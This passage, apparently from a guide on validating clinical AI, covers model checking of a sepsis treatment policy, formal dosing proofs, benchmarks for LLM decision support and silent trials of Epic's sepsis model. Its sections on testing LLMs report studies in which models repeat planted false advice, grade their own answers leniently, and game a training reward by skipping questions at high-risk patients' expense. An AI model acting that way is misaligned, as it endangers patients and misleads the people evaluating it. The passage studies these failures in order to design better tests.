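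A shield based on a clinical rule would be more useful to a hospital. For example, it could forbid withholding both drugs from a patient with very low blood pressure. Unlike the penalty that Festor and colleagues used, a shield blocks such a choice outright. But the guarantee lasts only while the shield is running. A network trained behind a shield could still choose a forbidden treatment once developers remove the shield.

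A model checker can also estimate how much a rule would lower survival, by comparing the best possible survival with and without the rule. In the toy model, forbidding a0 in state 0 lowers the best survival from 0.86 to 0.32. If a rule that clinicians consider obvious lowered survival this much in a sepsis model, they should suspect the model is wrong before giving up the rule.

### Following the learned policy

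To check the trained network, COOL-MC builds the Markov chain that the policy *induces*, the model that remains once the policy has made every choice. It begins at the starting state and adds every state that could come next. For each of these, it gives the network the group's measurements, records the treatment the network chooses, and adds the states that could follow. It repeats this until it finds no new states. Storm then evaluates queries on the finished chain.

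The induced chain can be much smaller than the full model if the policy never reaches most of the states. *COOL-MC* (2026), a study that used the tool on bridge maintenance, reports such a reduction. In the sepsis study, the policy reached all 717 states, and only the number of transitions fell, from 112,821 to 35,045. This 3.2-fold reduction is close to the average number of common treatments per state, so it probably came from dropping the treatments that the policy didn't choose. Sepsis patients arrive in many different conditions, and each state in the chain leads to about 49 others on average, so a policy is unlikely to avoid large parts of the model. The study therefore doesn't show that the tool would make a much larger sepsis model manageable.

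The queries do reveal things about the policy that the survival figure hides. It recommends neither drug in 32.4% of states and the highest fluid level without a vasopressor in another 20.4%. It recommends the highest level of both in 2.8%. These shares count a state that one patient in a thousand enters the same as one that half of all patients enter. The probabilities for patients are more informative:

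- 21.6% survive without the policy ever giving them either drug.
- 54.1% receive the highest fluid level without a vasopressor at some point.
- 10.3% receive the highest level of both drugs at some point.

An intensive care doctor would probably want to examine the 54.1%, given how much harm excess fluid can do. A different policy could give far less fluid with the same survival in the model, and comparing survival alone would not reveal the difference.

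### Removing and shuffling the inputs

Gross then used two methods to find out which measurements the network relies on. *Feature pruning* removes one input by setting all of that input's connections in the network to zero. The model checker then recalculates survival. *Permutation importance* leaves the network unchanged but shuffles one measurement's values between states to see how much the chosen treatments change.

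The total fluid given in the previous four hours was the most important measurement by both methods. Removing it lowered survival more than removing any other input. In the shuffling test, it was the most important measurement in 93.4% of states, and every patient passes through at least one of them. Gross concludes that the network may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition, and might therefore fail outside the model.

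That worry is reasonable, but low scores for each sign separately don't establish that the network ignores the patient's condition. The network saw only one fixed set of averages for each group of patients, and its task was to match each group to the right treatment. Any measurement that separates the groups well is useful for this, whatever its medical meaning. Many signs of illness also overlap, so if removing lactate makes little difference, the network may still be getting similar information from blood pressure and the SOFA score.

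The timing of the measurement is another possible cause. If the state and the treatment come from the same four-hour block, the fluid total is the dose clinicians were giving at the time, not the previous dose. The states would then group patients partly by the treatment they received, and the common treatments in each state would tend to match that dose. A network trained to find the best of those treatments would have to rely heavily on the fluid total. A data scientist can check in the code whether the state and the treatment come from the same block.

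Retraining the network without this input would also help. If it still reached 0.8751, developers could remove the dependence without changing that result. Removing all the signs of illness together would be a fairer test of whether the network uses them. Neither test would show that the advice is right for patients, but both would clarify what Gross's finding means.

### Turning a clinician's worry into a query

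A doctor might worry that the policy will withhold vasopressors from patients with low blood pressure. Gross gives this as an example of what the method could check, but doesn't report the result for the trained policy. The published shares of treatments don't show whether this happens. The policy gives no vasopressor in at least two thirds of states, but it could still give one in every state in the lowest quarter for blood pressure.

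To answer the question, the doctor first has to define low pressure, for example as a mean below 65 mmHg. The data scientist labels the states that meet the definition, and also labels every state in which the policy gives no vasopressor. The query is then

$$P_{=?}\bigl(\Diamond\,(\text{low\_bp}\wedge\text{no\_vasopressor})\bigr)$$

The result is the share of patients to whom this happens at least once. A high figure isn't necessarily bad, because doctors often give fluid first when pressure falls. Adding "no fluid" to the condition brings it close to the first dangerous scenario that Festor and colleagues defined. The team can also set a limit in advance, such as $P_{\le 0.01}$, and the checker tests whether the policy meets it.

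Other worries translate in the same way:

| Worry | Query |
|---|---|
| A patient already overloaded with fluid gets the highest fluid level | $P_{=?}(\Diamond\,(\text{overloaded}\wedge\text{max\_fluid}))$ |
| A patient dies without the policy ever having given a vasopressor | $P_{=?}(\text{no\_vasopressor}\ \,\mathcal U\ \,\text{died})$ |
| A patient reaches severe organ failure while receiving neither drug | $P_{=?}(\text{no\_treatment}\ \,\mathcal U\ \,\text{high\_sofa})$ |

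If a result is too high, the data scientist can list the states responsible and how often patients enter them. Clinicians can then read the charts of real patients who were in those states, as in trajectory inspection. Choosing charts this way is better than picking the strangest recommendations, because it finds the faults that would affect the most patients.

The labels need care, though, because a state with an average pressure of 68 isn't labelled as low but may contain patients at 50. Someone should count how many of the original records in each state meet the doctor's definition. Concerns about changes over time are also harder to express. The model described in the AMIA programme lowered the vasopressor dose as lactate rose, and a label for a single state can't capture that. Developers would have to add the previous lactate and dose to each state. With five vasopressor levels, adding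 the previous dose alone could make the model five times as large, leaving fewer patients from which to estimate each probability. Choudhary and colleagues warn that policies for their environment may produce sudden jumps in dose, and checking for these would also require the previous dose.

Gross suggests that clinicians could use COOL-MC to investigate and debug policies before deployment. The study reports no test of this with clinicians, and Gross writes that medical interpretation is outside their own expertise. Most doctors would need a data scientist to write the queries. A useful study would test whether the doctors then interpret the answers correctly, especially the minimums.

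### Exact answers from an uncertain model

Gross acknowledges that grouping patients into a few hundred states loses clinical detail, and that because the records come from 2001 to 2012, a policy that passes may not suit current patients. The tool also requires a fixed set of treatment levels, still handles very large models poorly, and can't directly check a policy that depends on a patient's history. Gross repeats Choudhary and colleagues' warning that nobody should use ICU-Sepsis to guide medical practice.

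The checker's exact answers also depend on transition probabilities estimated from limited numbers of patients, a problem that Gross's list covers only indirectly. If the 0.8 in the toy model came from 20 patients, 16 of whom survived, the true probability could plausibly be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.94. The checker would report a survival probability of 0.86 with a0 throughout, without showing that it could lie anywhere between 0.69 and 0.96 even if every other number in the model were perfect.

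Choudhary and colleagues also built a version of ICU-Sepsis with the AI Clinician's threshold of five records for each treatment in each state, instead of 20. The best policy's survival rate was then 96% instead of 88%. They suspect that the higher rate came from rare treatments that happened to turn out well. A model checker would have confirmed the 96% as readily as it confirmed the 88%, and a threshold of 20 may not remove all the luck either. With the threshold of 20, the clinicians' pattern of treatment gives 78% survival, so the best policy would prevent more than four in ten deaths just by choosing among familiar doses. That is hard to believe, because Park and colleagues found that knowing the treatments barely helped to predict how sick patients would become.

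Patient stays are also too short in the environment. Patients treated in the clinicians' usual way stay for an average of 9.2 blocks in the model, but 13.3 in the records. Queries about how long something takes would therefore be unreliable, and queries about whether something happens before a patient leaves might be too.

To get more than a single exact number, developers can give the model checker a range for each probability and ask for the worst case within those ranges, or they can rebuild the model from different samples of patients and repeat every query. In a related test, Choudhary and colleagues removed common treatments at random and measured how the results changed. The version with the lower threshold was less stable. These methods don't help if the four-hour blocks have put events in the wrong order, because every version of the model would contain the same mistake.

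### Proofs about other drugs

Formal verification is the general name for proving that a system meets a precise requirement. *Inductive Certificate Synthesis for Control Design* (2018) explains it with the example of an insulin delivery device, which must keep a patient's glucose within a proper range. If verification fails, the designer studies the faulty scenario and changes the device, perhaps by lowering the maximum dose. The example illustrates the process and is not evidence that a particular pump is safe. In a newer medical use, a second study titled *COOL-MC* (2026) applies Gross's kind of analysis to a neural network that orders platelets for a blood bank. The labelled conditions include empty and full stocks.

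*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee for a network that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. Too much vancomycin can damage the kidneys, while too little may fail to cure the infection. The paper proves that, in its model of the body, the network's doses never push the drug's concentration above a safe limit, however long treatment lasts. The guarantee is not probabilistic, and it covers every combination of inputs within the stated ranges, including those that never appeared in training.

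The proof depends on a condition that each dose must meet:

$$c+C_{\text{peak}}(f(c))\le C_{\text{safe}}$$

Here $c$ is the current concentration, $f(c)$ is the network's dose, $C_{\text{peak}}$ is the most that this dose can add and $C_{\text{safe}}$ is the limit. If the limit is 40 and the concentration is 25, the dose may add at most 15. The next dose comes only after the last one has peaked, so the concentration is by then falling from a safe level, and the same condition applies again. An automated solver checked that the network always meets the condition. A proof assistant, software that checks each step of a mathematical argument, then confirmed that meeting it at every dose keeps the concentration safe indefinitely.

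Splitting the work this way helps because network solvers can't easily handle the curves that describe how a drug is absorbed and cleared. Daggitt (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, discusses a similar drug-dosing problem and recommends proof assistants with mature calculus libraries. More complicated models of the body would also need general theorems about differential equations, which Daggitt describes as a modest addition.

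The vancomycin proof doesn't show that the network treats infections well. A network that gave almost no drug would also stay below the limit. Sirman and colleagues trained the network on 50 simulated patients and didn't evaluate its dosing, because they only wanted to demonstrate the method. They acknowledge that a bug in the solver could invalidate the result, since the proof assistant accepts the solver's answer without checking it.

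The model of the body is a bigger concern for patients. It treats the body as a single container and assumes patients swallow the drug, but hospitals give vancomycin into a vein for serious infections in the blood or organs because the gut absorbs very little of it. The formula for the total concentration also counts only the doses the network gives, so it leaves out any vancomycin already in the blood at the start. The team could probably adapt the argument to both situations, but the current theorem doesn't cover them.

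The stated ranges also exclude many patients. The proof applies to adults who weigh 50 to 100 kg and have a white blood cell count of 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre, although a healthy count can be as low as about 4,000. It also assumes that the rates at which a patient absorbs and clears the drug are known and constant, but a severe infection can change kidney function within a day. A hospital using such a controller would need a separate check that stops the controller whenever a patient falls outside these assumptions.

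## Testing decision support built on language models

Model checking requires a complete list of states and treatments, which a language model does not have. A language model can recommend any combination of tests, drugs, referrals and warnings, and it may phrase the same advice differently each time. Testers therefore have to decide for each case which answers would be safe and which could harm the patient. They should decide before reading the model's answer, because it is easy to agree with a fluent plan.

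In one case from Wu and colleagues' study of specialist advice, a woman with advanced melanoma had reacted badly to nivolumab, a cancer drug, and wanted to continue treatment. The answer from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was to hold the next dose and refer her urgently to an allergy specialist. The answer from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was to go ahead with a slower infusion, preventive drugs and checks every 15 minutes. The researchers use the second answer as their example of a weaker one, although it is orderly and mentions the risk of a worse reaction.

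A written answer can also do harm by leaving something out, and most of the severe errors in that study were omissions. A dosing policy, by contrast, always outputs a dose that a reviewer can judge.

### How NOHARM counts harm

Wu and colleagues' benchmark, NOHARM, breaks each answer into actions and compares them with a list of actions that doctors rated in advance. The cases come from 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which primary care doctors wrote to specialists for advice. Three physicians picked 149 candidates and changed details to protect patients' identities. Specialists then approved ten cases in each of ten specialties.

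To list what a doctor might do in each case, the team asked eight language models for appropriate and inappropriate suggestions, condensed the 17,278 replies into 4,249 actions, and had physicians check that each was plausible. Three doctors independently rated every action on a scale from 1 (taking it could cause severe harm) to 9 (leaving it out could cause severe harm). An error counts as severe only if all three doctors rated it that way.

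The main results cover 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. They include GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's MedGemma models, and tools from Doximity and OpenEvidence. Potentially severe errors occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Every system did better than taking no action, which would have led to a potentially severe error in 37% of cases, but doctors rarely do nothing while waiting for a specialist's reply.

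The clinical tools had the lowest error rates, whereas general-purpose models had performed better in the NYU Langone comparison. A hospital choosing between the two should therefore test both on its own cases. It should also be wary of small differences in rank. Mullie (2026), in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study*, announced a win for his employer's product, but Wu and colleagues detected no significant differences among the four clinical tools.

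The scoring may overstate omissions. It often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it, and many of the missing actions were counselling or follow-up that a doctor might arrange anyway. But doctors don't reliably add missing actions. In a randomized part of the study, 101 generalist physicians wrote better plans with GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources, yet they often left out appropriate actions that the model had suggested.

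### Writing local cases and rubrics

A hospital can use the same method on a smaller scale. It should draw cases at random from questions its own clinicians ask that fall within the intended-use statement, and leave gaps in the records unfilled. Wu and colleagues added missing details to some cases, and they acknowledge that this may have improved performance. For each gap, the clinicians writing the rubric should decide whether the right response is to ask for the missing fact or to act without it.

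Some test cases should contain conflicting information. HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted one fabricated recommendation into real discharge summaries, such as advice that a patient with a bleeding oesophagus drink cold milk. The nine tested models often repeated such advice. One of the researchers, quoted in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, said that how a claim was written affected the models' responses more than whether it was correct.

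Before anyone runs the model, two or three clinicians should independently list the required and forbidden actions for each case, then settle their differences. In one invented case, a ward doctor asks what to do next for a patient with sepsis whose mean arterial pressure is still 55 mmHg after the initial fluid. The patient has not yet received antibiotics. The allergy field is blank, but an old letter describes a life-threatening reaction to penicillin.

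| Action | Status | Severity of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Start suitable antibiotics now | Required | Severe |
| Start a vasopressor and call intensive care | Required | Severe |
| Point out the recorded penicillin reaction | Required | Severe |
| Take blood cultures first, if this causes no real delay | Required | Moderate |
| Give a penicillin without resolving the conflict | Forbidden | Severe |
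| Wait for culture results before treating | Forbidden | Severe |
| Give further fluid liberally or restrictively | Either is acceptable | None |

The sepsis guidelines accept both approaches in the last row, so a rubric that required one of them would mark reasonable answers as wrong. A model will also suggest actions that are not in the rubric. Reviewers should rate these without knowing which system suggested them, add them to the rubric, and apply the updated rubric to every system's answers.

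### Grading the answers

At least two clinicians should grade each answer separately, without seeing the system's name or each other's marks, and a third can settle disagreements. Removing the name may not hide the source. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, experts could still recognize answers from systems that look up guidelines. The organizer can standardize the layout, have someone else check the citations, and ask reviewers to guess the source. If they guess well, the blinding has failed and the organizer should report that.

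Evaluators should report severe, moderate and mild errors separately, and distinguish omissions from harmful recommendations. NOHARM's main score combines them, counting one severe error as much as 24 mild ones. This is a reasonable way to rank systems, but a hospital needs a separate limit on severe errors.

### How many cases are enough

If reviewers find no harmful answers in 300 independent cases, the $3/n$ rule gives an upper limit of about 1% for the true rate, or 100 harmful answers in 10,000 uses. One harmful answer in the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%. These limits assume that the reviewers catch every harmful answer. If they miss a fifth, the 1% limit rises to 1.25%.

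A harmful answer rate of about 1% is realistic. In the clinic trial reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, an expert panel rated 11 of 1,000 outputs linked to urgent alerts as unsafe and inappropriate. A system with that error rate would have about a 4% chance of producing no such outputs in a 300-case test.

Testers can't reach 300 by rewording a few cases. For each of NOHARM's 100 original cases, specialists chose ten changes, such as an extra item of medical history, that should not alter the advice. All the models did worse on these variants, so the rewording is a useful test, but results for versions of the same case tend to resemble each other. If $n$ cases each have $m$ versions, the number of independent cases that would carry as much information is roughly

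$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ measures how similar the results are within a case, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Wu and colleagues found values from 0.5 to 0.85. NOHARM's 1,100 tasks are therefore worth about 116 to 183 independent cases. Thirty local cases in ten versions each would be worth only 35 to 55, and a clean result would leave a harmful rate of 5% to 9% plausible.

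A better design uses 300 different patients and counts a patient as a failure if any version of the question produces a severe error. Testers can then apply the $3/n$ rule to patients, and the result also covers changes in wording.

### Repeated runs, safety reminders and reruns

A model can give different answers to identically worded prompts. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on a Mount Sinai-led experiment published in *Communications Medicine* in September. The researchers gave clinical instructions that conflicted with safety to 20 models with downloadable weights, and each model chose between potentially harmful and safe actions. Some prompts included a brief reminder to verify the request or escalate it.

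The models chose a potentially harmful action 16.6% of the time without a reminder and 10.1% of the time with one. The rate fell for 19 of the 20 models. That is a worthwhile improvement for a few added words, but about one choice in ten was still potentially harmful. The multiple-choice format also gave the models a safe option to pick, which real questions don't. A hospital testing a reminder should include safe requests, because a model that challenged every instruction would also make fewer harmful choices.

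The experiment produced more than 10 million outputs from only 601 cases, of which 501 were variants of 50 templates. This repetition is more useful for measuring consistency than for covering a wide range of cases. The model's answers stayed in one category in 80.4% of the groups of ten identical runs. In the other fifth they varied, sometimes between safe and potentially harmful. If a model gives a harmful answer in one run out of ten on average, a single run will miss it 90% of the time, and ten runs will miss it 35% of the time.

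Developers can also run a model several times on the same case and keep only the steps that recur in most runs. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* tested this kind of filter. For 10 of 21 models, it would have removed every harmful step copied from the clinician in the deadliest category. But the filter can't add an action that the model never suggests, so it does little about omissions.

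The hospital should rerun the test after any change of model or prompt, even one that looks like an improvement. When Wu and colleagues tried a prompt that asked for complete recommendations, the general-purpose models scored higher but the clinical tools scored lower, probably because the makers of the clinical tools had already tuned the built-in instructions.

The cases used to adjust a prompt can't also serve as the final test. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Policies*, used two automatic methods to improve a prompt on 50 rare-disease cases, and both resulting prompts contained answers to particular cases. With the better-scoring prompt, the model ranked the right disease first in 68% of those cases but in 49% of 320 new ones. The model's accuracy without tuning also fell, from 42% to 33%, so the new cases were somewhat harder, but that explains only part of the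 drop.

### When one model can grade another

Testing ten versions of each of 300 patient cases produces 3,000 answers, or 6,000 readings if two reviewers read every answer. Few hospitals can do this after every update, so using a language model in place of the reviewers is attractive.

The evidence for language models as graders is best on narrow tasks. NOHARM's grader is a language model that finds the actions in an answer and matches them to the doctors' list, and another model then corrects its mistakes. Doctors had already decided which actions were harmful, so the grader only had to recognize them. NOHARM compared the grader with three physicians on 1,410 judgements using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The grader's average kappa with the physicians was 0.80, compared with 0.78 between the physicians themselves.

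Language models are less dependable as graders when the judgements are broader. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies and compared agreement rates for 13 of them. In those 13, graders agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. The rate also depends on how agreement is defined. One grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Only 8 of the 54 studies of decision support concerned treatment, where a wrong grade could do the most harm.

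*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) compared nine graders with ten physicians on short answers to exam-style questions. The best grader, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.69 with the physicians' consensus, while individual physicians averaged 0.71 with the consensus of their colleagues. But four of the five models that graded their own answers marked them 8 to 16 percentage points more favourably than graders from other model families did. Physicians declined to judge more often as questions got harder, with a median rate of 14% for the hardest group. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini never declined, so they did not flag any answers for a clinician to check.

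Using several graders doesn't reliably solve this. *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) used five models to score answers for seven kinds of harm and took the median score. Gemma 3 27B scored social harm at about twice the panel's average, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored factual harm at 0.4 times the average. The median limits the effect of such extremes, but it misses a serious error that only two of the five models detect. One panel member, Ministral-14B, had also written the answers. In Philipp and colleagues' study, the best five-model vote raised kappa by only 0.001 over Gemini 3 Flash alone.

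*AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking a grader's agreement with physicians separately for each criterion. This is sound advice, because overall agreement can hide the failures that matter most. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and a grader finds 10 of them and wrongly flags 10 safe ones. It agrees with the physicians on 98% of answers but misses half of the harmful ones.

The hospital should measure the grader model's sensitivity on answers that clinicians have already judged harmful, including dangerous omissions. If it catches 95 of 100 such answers, its true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 89%. A grader that passes this test can grade answers to reworded questions and routine reruns, provided it comes from a different model family than the system under test. Clinicians should still grade the main 300 cases, read every answer the grader flags as severe, and check a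 random sample of the answers it passes. The hospital needs to repeat the comparison with clinicians' judgments whenever it changes the grader.

### Systems that ask questions first

Some systems gather information over several turns before they recommend anything, so testers have to examine the conversation as well as the final advice. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, show how a single score can hide what happened along the way. They trained MedGemma-4B-it, a small medical model from Google, on three simulated tasks: investigating chest or abdominal pain, reviewing requests for repeat prescriptions, and adjusting the dose of a drug that prevents blood clots. Its reward was

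$$R=U-0.03\,n$$

where $U$ is the value of the final action for that patient's true condition and $n$ is the number of questions asked. In one emergency, the ideal strategy asked four questions and chose emergency treatment, for a reward of 0.95 − 0.12 = 0.83. The trained model most often asked one question and admitted the patient without emergency treatment, for a reward of 0.17.

The table compares the model before and after training on this reward. For repeat prescriptions, the "before" model had already been trained on example conversations.

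| Task | Average reward | Reward on high-risk cases | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | 0.251 → 0.285 | 0.160 → 0.098 | 2.5 → 1.8 |
| Repeat prescriptions | 0.318 → 0.431 | 0.195 → 0.032 | 2.8 → 1.3 |
| Clot prevention | −0.022 → −0.012 | 0.396 → 0.627 | 2.8 → 1.4 |

In the first two tasks, the average improved because the model asked fewer questions, but its results for high-risk patients got worse. In the third, the reward rose even for patients at high risk of clots, but Murphy and Saenz found that the model was treating aggressively on little information, asking only one question in 91% of conversations. Heavy treatment suits patients likely to form clots but endangers those likely to bleed, so a good score on the first group can hide needless escalation in the second.

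The patients were simulated, with yes-or-no findings, and only two of the 60 cases in the pain test were high-risk. The study therefore shows that this kind of failure can happen, but not how often it happens in larger commercial systems. Giving the model extra reward during training for informative questions raised its average reward on the pain cases to 0.313, but it still asked only 2.1 questions per case, compared with 3.9 for the ideal strategy. Another version asked 4.4 questions per case and investigated mild cases too much.

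For decision support built on a language model, the rubric should list the facts the model must obtain before it recommends anything, such as kidney function before it renews certain drugs. Reviewers then read the transcript and mark skipped checks, escalations without supporting findings, and questions that could not have changed the decision. Testers should also include many more high-risk cases than a random sample would supply, and report the results for those cases separately.

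### Comparison with the Coalition for Health AI's framework

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US group that includes health systems and technology companies, publishes recommended measures for decision support. Its *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* labels each measure for use before implementation, after it, or both. Before implementation, it suggests at least 90% agreement with specialty guidelines, only verifiable citations, and made-up content in fewer than 5% of outputs with references. It also recommends testing with incomplete, confusing and adversarial questions, as the procedure above does.

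CHAI asks for two checks that a harm rubric can miss, which are accuracy by age, sex, race and other characteristics, and a comparison between sites. For the comparison, it suggests a drop of no more than 5% to 10%. A hospital can add both checks to its own test, but 300 cases split into ten groups leave only 30 in each, and finding no harmful outputs in 30 cases doesn't rule out a true rate of about 10%.

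The percentage targets are less useful for judging danger. An invented journal title and an invented drug dose both count as made-up content, and an answer that agrees with a guideline on nine of ten points might still omit the antibiotic. CHAI recommends measuring how many clinically important risks a system misses, but it sets no limit on severe errors and doesn't specify how many cases to test.

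The largest difference is in timing. CHAI lists clinician scoring of answers for correctness, completeness and potential harm as a post-implementation measure. A hospital that followed this label literally could let a system advise on real patients before any clinician had scored its answers for harm. There is little reason to wait, because clinicians can score answers to past questions without putting patients at risk.

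## Running the system silently on local patients

Old records are more complete than current patients' records because late laboratory results have arrived and staff have corrected typing errors. A retrospective test can therefore use information that would not yet have reached the software on the ward.

A silent trial removes this advantage. The hospital connects the system to its live records, runs it on current patients as their data arrive, and stores the output where the clinicians treating them can't see it. Later, the team compares the stored output with what happened to the patients.

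Hiding the output protects patients from its mistakes and keeps the comparison fair. Clinicians who see a sepsis alarm may order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the usual definition of sepsis, so the alarm can help create the sepsis record used to judge whether it was correct. Wong and colleagues faced this problem in their 2026 study of the newer Epic Sepsis Model, because the four health systems had already switched its alerts on. Recorded sepsis didn't rise afterwards, which is reassuring. They wrote that testing both versions silently would have been ideal, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for care. A silent trial is therefore much easier to run before staff start using a system than after.

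### Connecting the system and comparing its inputs

A model at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children failed its first silent trial because of a problem that its accuracy on old data could not have revealed. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes the model, which uses ultrasound images to predict whether an infant's swollen kidney has an obstruction that will need surgery. On images held back from the original dataset, its AUROC was 0.90. Between August and December 2020, a research team ran it on 523 kidneys without showing the results to the infants' doctors. The AUROC fell to 0.50, no better than chance, and at the chosen threshold the model flagged every kidney.

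The main problem turned out to be the format of the image files. The original images were JPEGs, which discard fine detail to save space, and the new ones were PNGs, which keep it. Once the team saved the new images as JPEGs too, the AUROC rose to 0.85. The team had also suspected a change in the patients. The new infants were younger, at an average of 35 weeks instead of 61, and more of the obstructions were on the right, but giving the model each infant's age and the side of the obstruction barely helped.

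That figure could have overstated the model's performance, because it came from the same images the team had used to find the fix. They retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial on new patients, where the AUROC was 0.91.

A hospital can look for such faults before it measures accuracy. For each input, the data scientist compares the live values with the training values, including their units, the share of missing values, and the delay between measurement and arrival. Lactate values are nine times as high in milligrams per decilitre as in millimoles per litre, so if a laboratory reports in milligrams, a model trained on millimoles would receive values suggesting that every patient was in shock.

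*How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment* (Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues, 2022) describes similar checks for a model at the same hospital that estimates the risk of deterioration from bedside monitor readings. These readings can arrive late, in the wrong order or not at all, so the team replays old signals through the live software and compares the results with those of an existing program. They also log every system failure. In a speed test, half of the messages got through in under five seconds, but a tenth took more than a minute.

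### Prevalence and the alert threshold

Even if the inputs are right, the chance that an alarm is correct can differ between hospitals because the condition may be more common at some than at others. Suppose a system has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, so it flags 80% of patients with the condition and 10% of patients without it.

| Out of 1,000 patients | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 2% |
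|---|---|---|
| Have the condition | 100 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 80 | 16 |
| Wrongly flagged | 90 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 80/170 = 47% | 16/114 = 14% |

In general, if $p$ is the prevalence,

$$\text{PPV}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times p}{\text{sensitivity}\times p+(1-\text{specificity})(1-p)}$$

At the first hospital, nearly half of the patients the system flags have the condition. At the second, where the condition is rarer, only one in seven flagged patients has it, even though the software works equally well. The AUROC doesn't show this difference because it doesn't depend on prevalence.

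The hospital can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more patients. It should choose the threshold from its own data. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 on the same 100-point scale. If the health system that needed 14 had used 37, it would have missed many more cases than it expected. It makes sense to set the threshold on the first batch of patients scored silently and measure performance on the next.

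### What went wrong with the first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model caught 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709, a sensitivity of 33%. It flagged 6,971 stays in total, so its positive predictive value was 12%.

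Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. So the model had learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognize as sepsis, and when. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but he thought its definition of sepsis mattered less to hospitals and patients.

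In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) then measured how much the model's accuracy depended on timing. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis, and calculated the results three times.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
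| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians ordered any sepsis test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, a flagged patient was about as likely to have sepsis as any other patient in the hospital. This result matters because in 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria, and an alarm after that order mostly repeats what they already suspect. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some of the model's inputs probably reflect clinicians' suspicion. The model also had less data early in a stay, which may explain part of the drop.

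Epic disputed the 2021 results. According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had used a hypothetical setup with a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that doctors and nurses on a ward would need a higher one. Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients with sepsis who didn't get antibiotics in time and might otherwise have been missed.

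The second point is fair, since finding those patients is the purpose of an early warning. But staff would have had to assess 6,971 flagged patients to find the 183, or about 38 for each. The first point doesn't justify the model's performance, because a higher threshold would have missed even more than two thirds of the cases. Epic's broader argument, that each hospital has to tune the system before using it, supports local validation.

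Other hospitals had similar trouble. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. Within a six-hour window, the model's sensitivity was 14.7%, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

### Silent trials of the newer version

Epic started work on a second version of its sepsis model in February 2021, before the critical study appeared, and released it in 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reported that the company had switched to Sepsis-3, the current international definition. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported that Epic also began to recommend training the model on each hospital's own data before clinical use.

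Two groups in the Boston area have since run it silently. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trained it on about 250,000 earlier visits to the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, then ran it on 198,494 new ones. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, used the standard version, without local training, for 31,951 stays at three Tufts hospitals. The results below use each patient's highest score before sepsis began, or over the whole stay if it never did. (At Tufts, only the last eight hours before sepsis counted.)

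| Study | Version | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Otles and colleagues, Michigan | First | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | Second, locally tuned | 0.82–0.92 | 60% (fixed in advance) | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues, silent | Second, locally trained | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
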